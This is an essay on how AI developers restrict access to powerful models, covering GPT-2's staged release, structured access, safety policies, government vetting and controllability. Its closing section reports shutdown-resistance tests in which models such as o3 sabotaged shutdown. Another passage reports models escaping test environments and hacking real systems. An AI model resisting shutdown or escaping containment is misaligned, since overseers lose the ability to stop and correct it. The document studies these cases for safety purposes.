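# Managed access to powerful AI systems: controllability and delayed diffusion

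## Ways of releasing an AI model

Managed access means giving an AI model only to chosen users, or only in limited form, under conditions the developer can enforce and change. Developers use it when they judge a model too risky to release openly but too useful to withhold, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It is one of several ways to release a model, which differ mainly in who holds the weights.

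Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The largest version of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users reach the model through an app, such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A university can run R1 on its own machines without DeepSeek knowing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight from open-source models in the second *International AI Safety Report*, because most developers who publish weights don't release their training data and training code.

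### From internal use to download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table condenses them to the four that matter most for managed access. In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, to more users or in fuller form, and reviews the results between steps. This is better understood as movement along the range from closed to open, though Solaiman counts it as a separate level.

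| Who has the model | Example | What the developer can still do | What it has given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's own staff | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced | Change, limit or delete the model at will | Outside scrutiny, and the uses outsiders would have found |
| Selected partners | The two larger GPT-2 models, May 2019 | Vet each user, set terms, end the arrangement | Certainty that no partner passes on a login or a copy |
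| The public, through hosted access | ChatGPT | Watch and cap use, ban accounts, repair safeguards, retire the model | Close knowledge of who is asking and why |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | DeepSeek R1 | Set licence terms, publish a better version | Monitoring, repair and recall of every copy already out |

A partner can receive either a login or a copy of the weights. The developer can cancel a login, but its control over a copy depends on the partner's honesty and computer security. Solaiman considered gated downloads technically unreliable because researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer cannot see who passes on a password or the weights. Gating still restricts access, though sometimes only briefly. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, ahead of a planned release of the weights, and somebody leaked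 them 12 days later.

Hosting gives the developer the most control over a model while still allowing public access. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. None of this works on a copy that someone has downloaded. OpenAI (2024) told a US government consultation that, together with Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using two of its hosted models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The company sells hosted access and so has a stake in this argument, but it is hard to dispute that hosting makes this kind of intervention possible. The main drawback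 of hosting is that outside researchers can't study the model as deeply, since they usually see only its inputs and outputs.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Safeguards (measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as trained refusals and filters) can also be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. But publishing the weights also lets people without much money study the model, adapt it to a minority language, or use it on medical records that they could not send to an outside company. A few developers also publish the training data and code, as the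 research collective EleutherAI did with GPT-J, so that others can rebuild the model with changes of their own.

Placing models on a single spectrum from closed to open simplifies how they are released. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, prefer to ask which group gets which kind of access to which part of a model. For example, an auditor might read the training data without having the weights, while a paying customer might retrain a hosted model on company documents without seeing the original training data or the weights. They warn that the idea of a spectrum can suggest that usefulness and risk rise evenly with openness, for which there is little evidence.

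### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue almost any opening with a page of more or less coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 14 February 2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and bulk spam and phishing. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and withheld the three larger ones, the dataset, and the training code.

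OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It thought that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Delay was therefore the stated purpose from the beginning. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the later steps in the release of GPT-2. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the models under agreements that OpenAI had negotiated one by one, which it found slow and hard to standardise.

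Two of these partners produced results relevant to the release of the full model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre found that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four different ideologies after further training on extremist writing. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on a detector alone.

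OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. Its staff had monitored public forums where people plan disinformation and harassment. They found discussion of using GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but it had faded by mid-May. They found no working tools or large-scale abuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method cannot detect what a government or a careful criminal group does in private. Few people had access to the full model for most of those months, so the monitoring also could not show whether GPT-2 was never very dangerous or whether holding it back had worked.

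By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made a replica and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues on a replica described in *OpenGPT-2*. They released its 1.5 billion weights that August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the public code of another text generator, Grover, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. On most standard datasets, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

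They published partly to show how easy it was, and partly because they believed that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text and that defenders therefore needed one. Their dataset was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

So for a model of this class, the restriction delayed diffusion by around six months, not nine. That is somewhat longer than the "at least a couple of months" that Howard (2019) expected a replica to take in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement. He calculated that 80 rented graphics processors could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard welcomed the delay, comparing it to the custom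 in computer security of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he noted that a foreign government planning to disrupt an election can find $100,000, while small groups that might study or counter such a campaign often cannot.

Other critics were harsher. In early reactions collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open" and accused it of spreading fear while thwarting reproducibility. Some suspected a publicity stunt, a charge Fortune (2025) still mentioned six years later.

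Hugh Zhang made the most developed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separates destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Zhang argues that restriction is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. On this view, Photoshop has done so little damage because people know that photos can be faked, and secrecy about a language model delays the same awareness. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

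Zhang's argument holds up fairly well for GPT-2, but it is much less useful for a model that can break into computers, because a working attack on a hospital's software still works after the hospital learns that such attacks exist. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) highlights a warning in a retrospective by Jack Clark, one of the people behind the original decision, that someone can be right about what is coming and still badly wrong about when. By then, Willison notes, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20.

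### Structured access

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights private and offered the model through an API, at first only to approved customers for approved uses. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the model was too large and expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a model that is already public. Because the API also served OpenAI's commercial interests, it is difficult to say how much caution influenced the decision.

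In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, defines the term as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer must limit how people use the system and prevent them from undoing those limits by modifying or reproducing it. Limits can be built into the software, for instance as a filter on answers, or into the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a language model making medical diagnoses can vet customers and turn away those who want it for that purpose, without removing medicine from the training text. Customers who have the model's weights can get around both kinds of limit, because they can retrain the model without the filter or give a copy to somebody who was never vetted.

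Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Someone who shares it as information must give users either too little to run it or enough to do anything they like with it. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could use it however they liked. Users can also pass the information on, and the person who released it cannot take it back.

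Hosting avoids the problem by letting people use the model without giving them a copy, so they have nothing to retrain or reverse-engineer. This meets the second requirement and helps with the first, because every request passes through the developer's computers. There the developer can check it against the rules, treat customers differently, and tighten the rules when some use turns out badly. Being able to tighten the rules matters because misuse is hard to foresee. After two years of running its API, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Shevlane also considered ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive that any change ruins performance, but judged that this would be difficult.

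By this standard, the release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because OpenAI controlled which files people got and when, but not what they did with them. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure. Restricting the model's size was also a crude way to limit misuse, since a smaller GPT-2 was worse at everything, including harmless uses.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane acknowledges this danger but says governments or independent bodies could set the rules that the host enforces. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters hope, because each user can use the technology but has no say over how others use it, and people who already have authority or money are often best placed to benefit. These points seem right, although in 2020 OpenAI itself set the rules for GPT-3.

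Controls on reproduction protect a developer's model against copying, but they do not prevent another laboratory from training an equally good model from scratch, as several groups did in 2019.

Managed access therefore raises three questions. Should a developer restrict access to a powerful model before anyone outside has it, when outsiders can't yet test the reasons for themselves? What does it take for someone to control a model once people are using it? And does restriction do more than delay others from getting the same capability, given that Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones?

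## Deciding before release which models to hold back

Several AI companies have written procedures for deciding before release whether to restrict a model. The developer describes in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough for the capabilities it finds. It then decides whether to release the model to everyone, to a limited group, or not at all. Two decisions in 2026 followed this procedure only loosely. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a danger its policy had no threshold for, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol because the US government asked it to.

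### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards if a future model had it. Anthropic published the first company policy built on such thresholds in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability at the time) to publish safety frameworks.

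Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | A model crosses it if it could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep its present protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
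| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Give a well-funded team the help it would otherwise need from one of a few hundred leading specialists | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Publish what it knows about the model's abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
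| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Better security, full logs of internal AI development, and outside review of its risk reports | A strong argument that covers states, malicious staff and the model itself |

These thresholds are written as descriptions rather than test scores, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic used to specify tests in advance, but its most accurate tests changed too often for that. In October 2024 it began to require an argument that a model was well short of the threshold instead.

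Biological risk has proved especially hard to judge. Anthropic (2026), explaining its February revision of the policy, wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that passes such tests may still be of little use to a beginner trying to make a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards in unclear cases like this one.

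At Anthropic, the company's experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, afterward. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

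### The commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready, the company would have to stop. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

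Anthropic now commits to delaying a model in two situations. It will wait if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its rivals can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold. A model that was very good at breaking into computers but did not cross that threshold would trigger neither, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

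Anthropic said it made the change because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and because the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that some of the protections higher levels would need were beyond any single company, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". And it argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that because crossing a threshold could force a pause, the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one.

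The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic describes roughly that situation in 2026, so it could probably have used the exception without formally breaking its commitment.

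In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it better to drop the commitments openly than silently. Williams and Freund moved from a rather negative view to a more positive one for much the same reason, and they valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they doubted that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm anyone as much as a pause would, and they noted that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. The main loss, it seems to me, is that in most cases the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to withhold a model, though the company must still explain a release.

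### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after it dropped the commitment. The model could find weaknesses in software and exploit them with little human help. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme.

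None of Anthropic's thresholds covered this danger. Earlier versions of the policy had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, though not as a formal category, and version 3.0 removed the listing. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guessed that Anthropic thought such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The July version, three months after Mythos, still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still hold the model back. On 2 April it had amended the policy to make clear that it might pause development or deployment in cases its written commitments did not cover. The decision on Mythos therefore depended on the judgement of the company's leaders.

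Outsiders could check part of that judgement because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

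Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network for testing how far a model can carry an attack by itself. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

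Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have ended after about 18 steps on average, not far beyond Opus. The clearest advance was therefore that Mythos could sometimes complete an attack. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a higher limit.

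The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test barely measured its ability to attack industrial equipment. By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder, no model had passed "Cooling Tower" before. A pre-release test covers only one version of a model, and in this case the results were out of date in about a month.

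Both ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no human defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's staff had also told it to attack and given it network access. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These results support Anthropic's view that there was a real capability to restrict, but they don't show how much damage a general release would have done. That also depends on how many people would have misused the model and how well Anthropic could have stopped them.

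Such evidence is relatively easy to gather in cybersecurity, where AISI could run the same simulated attack ten times and count the steps. A comparable test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon takes months of laboratory work, and researchers cannot safely complete it. Developers will therefore usually have less evidence when deciding about a biological danger.

### Government vetting

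On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a part in these decisions. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the limited release.

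The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out basing a licensing system on it. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would handicap US companies against Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The first prominent case came before the 60 days were up. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its new flagship model and said it planned to make the model generally available within weeks (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The government had approved by name each of the roughly 20 partners that received it (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the administration had asked for the staggered launch. Two White House offices had raised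 concerns, and officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot (2026).

OpenAI warned that this kind of access should not become the default. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July. The restriction had lasted 13 days. Formally, OpenAI could have refused the request, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might not have felt free to do so.

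Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a more formal system. His 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Government agencies or organisations they license would carry out the tests, and the government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, favours industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

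### Is it right to decide early?

The main argument for restricting a model before release is that a developer can undo a restriction more easily than a release. OpenAI opened Sol to the public after 13 days, but nobody can recall published weights. A developer that does not know how dangerous a model is can start with a small group of users and decide whether to widen access as it learns more.

This argument is strongest against publishing weights. A developer that offers hosted access can still withdraw the model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. But withdrawal does not return stolen data or reopen a hospital that an attacker has already shut down, so there is still some reason to begin with fewer users. Restricting access also causes losses that cannot be undone. While the restriction lasts, organisations outside the chosen group go without the model, and some of them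 could have used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

A developer may also overestimate the danger. OpenAI feared large-scale abuse of GPT-2 but found no strong evidence of it, and Anthropic has applied strict safeguards to models whose biological risk it could not establish. Overestimates are likely when a company treats every unclear result as a warning. This is a good reason to keep restrictions short and let outsiders repeat the tests, but a weaker reason to release a model before its risks are understood, because for some capabilities the first clear evidence of danger would be a successful attack.

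Critics also suspect companies of profiting from scarcity. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and the few customers who receive it gain an advantage over their competitors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 on the news that it was holding back its next model. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and a rise does not show why the company acted. Anthropic also loses sales while it delays a launch. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Tests by a body such as AISI, which does not sell the model, are a better guide to the danger than guesses about motives.

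The complaint about informal vetting is harder to answer. TechSpot found it unclear how a customer could qualify for Sol. The tests under the June order are classified, and the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company that officials turn away therefore has no means of appeal under the order and no published standard to cite. Officials could favour a well-connected firm without outsiders noticing.

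Amodei's proposal would replace this with a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that the process could prevent such calls completely. He expects the government's decisions to remain contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Anthropic's difficulty with biological tests suggests he is right. Published criteria and a right of appeal would still help, since a company could at least challenge a decision that ignored the evidence.

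### Models too dangerous to use internally

A developer can still use a model that it holds back from the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Others wanted to stop training new ones.

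Restricting a model to internal use prevents malicious customers from misusing it, but the model could still do something its developers did not intend. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. Mills attributes one of these incidents, a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to unreleased models. Employees may also work with versions that have fewer restrictions than the public product. If they use a model to help train its successor, a fault in the model could affect the successor.

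An Anthropic spokesperson conceded the point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company's policy partly covers internal use by requiring it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. But staff may be using the model throughout those 30 days. The objection does not count against restricting public access, because public release would expose the same model to more people, but it does mean that a developer needs to decide about internal use separately and earlier.

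Amodei's November essay described several measures of this kind. Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. It had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with access similar to an employee's. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

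Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block the risky ones. The company found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

It had also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Training would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more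 than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would slow AI development as a whole. In its model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

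These forecasts have wide margins of error, and they don't measure what Amodei had in mind when he called the delay substantial. A company can lose much of its lead through a six-week delay even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. The delay also gives Anthropic's security staff more time to protect the weights before the new model exists.

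## What controllability means for a deployed model

Restricting a model does little good unless someone can enforce the restriction while people are using the model. Engineers call the ability to do this controllability. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC formally defined the term in 2022 and built on that definition in a specification, TS 8200, in April 2024.

### The engineering definition

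ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how the system functions. The controller can be a person or another machine, but it must be separate from the AI system. The system must show its state clearly enough for the controller to act, and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

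A state is a stage of operation that someone can recognise from the system's internal values or from its behaviour. The specification distinguishes being in a safe state from working as specified. An AI that wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the risk has failed at its job without becoming unsafe. A system can also work exactly as specified and still be unsafe. In an "out of control state", the system is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out workable instructions, for instance because communications have broken down.

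Controllers act through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over. The handover alone does not change what the system is doing. Suppose an engineer takes over an AI agent (a model joined to software that lets it run commands and carry out a task over many steps). The engineer still has to work out what the agent has done so far and whether to stop it. ISO/IEC therefore says designers should estimate the time, energy and complexity a handover involves. Intervening also has drawbacks, and some of its side effects are permanent. An operator who halts an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse condition than if the agent had finished.

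The specification also requires developers to verify that control works. They must run functional tests, which check that a control does what it should, and non-functional tests, which in software engineering usually cover qualities such as speed and reliability.

This framework best suits machines with a limited number of states, such as lifts. ISO/IEC concedes that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so the model may enter states its designers never identified. Observing a language model is therefore usually harder than intervening. For example, a switch that cuts off an agent's computing power is easy to build, but knowing when to use it is much harder.

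*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "controllability" differently, to mean how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. It recommends that developers evaluate frontier models for controllability as well as for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators would check whether users find the answers helpful, whether the model invents facts or produces toxic text, and whether it refuses harmful requests even when someone tries to trick it. They would also look for failures that are harder to detect, such as an ability to deceive the evaluators. According to the paper, evaluating controllability is likely to be harder than testing for dangerous capabilities. One reason is probably that a single success proves a capability, while no number of good answers proves that a model will behave well in untested situations.

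ISO/IEC's definition concerns whether someone can intervene, while the 2023 definition concerns how often anyone would need to. Anderljung and colleagues cover intervention separately, recommending that developers keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a deployed model quickly.

### Provider, model and user

People use "control" for at least three different things. The first is the provider's power to see and limit what people do with the model. The second is the model's compliance with instructions, including an instruction to stop. The third is the user's ability to steer the model towards the work they want and correct it when it goes wrong. The standard ISO/IEC 25059 calls this third kind user controllability and treats it as part of usability.

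A system can have any of these without the others. A university that runs DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines can retrain it, rewrite its instructions and switch it off, while DeepSeek can do none of these things to that copy. An airline can read every conversation with its chatbot and close the service, but a customer may be unable to get the chatbot to discuss anything except flights. If a hosted agent does not stop when asked, its provider can still cut off its computing power.

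Managed access depends mainly on the provider's control over the model. But the provider also has to consider whether the model follows instructions when it acts by itself, and the selected users gain little if they can't steer it. To cover all three, controllability can be defined as the degree to which a responsible person can observe, limit, correct, stop and withdraw a system in use.

A provider's control over a deployed model consists of several abilities, and it can lose some while keeping others. The table compares these abilities across five forms of release. Safeguarded open weights come with default protections such as trained refusals, while unrestricted open weights have few or none. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail.

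| Can the provider... | Internal use | Gated hosting | Public hosting | Safeguarded open weights | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See use? | Yes, if it monitors its own staff and tests | Yes, and it knows who the users are | Yes, but often not who is asking | No | No |
| Refuse requests? | Yes, though tests often run without filters | Yes, with exceptions for vetted users | Yes, unless someone finds a jailbreak | Only until a user removes the refusals | No |
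| Cut off a user? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the person may open a new account | No | No |
| Change the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by publishing a new version | Only by publishing a new version |
| Stop a running agent? | Yes, on its own machines | It can stop the model's replies | It can stop the model's replies | No | No |
| Withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 | No, existing copies remain | No, existing copies remain |

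Gated and public hosting give the provider almost the same technical powers. Gating mainly helps the provider know who its users are, which makes it easier to investigate them, enforce its terms and keep banned users out. The provider loses much more control by publishing the weights.

The difference between the two kinds of open weights is smaller but still matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between release policies and assumes that a sophisticated adversary can strip out default safeguards. These safeguards may still deter opportunists, though with some inconvenience to legitimate users. Researchers are also trying to make them harder to remove.

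An agent is harder to stop than a chatbot. If the host stops supplying the model's replies, the agent can't plan further steps, but a program it has already started on another computer keeps running. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, whether anyone can halt a system depends on what the model produces, what the surrounding program has permission to do, and who controls those permissions. A company that gives an agent the passwords to its own servers may therefore be better able to stop it than the model's provider.

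### Tests of whether models accept being stopped

A host can cut off an agent without its cooperation, but many operators can only send it a message. An agent with wide permissions might also be able to interfere with the means of stopping it. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown while working through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down its simulated computer. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, and sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

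A survival drive is only one possible explanation. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the same test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told it that complying with shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, as did o3 and o4-mini when given the same wording. The team did not rule out self-preservation, but considered the test too ambiguous to show it.

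Palisade then repeated its experiment with stricter wording, telling o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, even an unfinished task. Resistance fell but often did not end, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. The two teams therefore disagree about how far clear instructions solve the problem. For an operator, the motive matters less than it might seem. Shutdown gets in the way of almost every goal, so a model that resists only to finish its work has a reason to resist during nearly any task. But if finishing the task is the only motive, a developer can do more to reduce the resistance with instructions and training.

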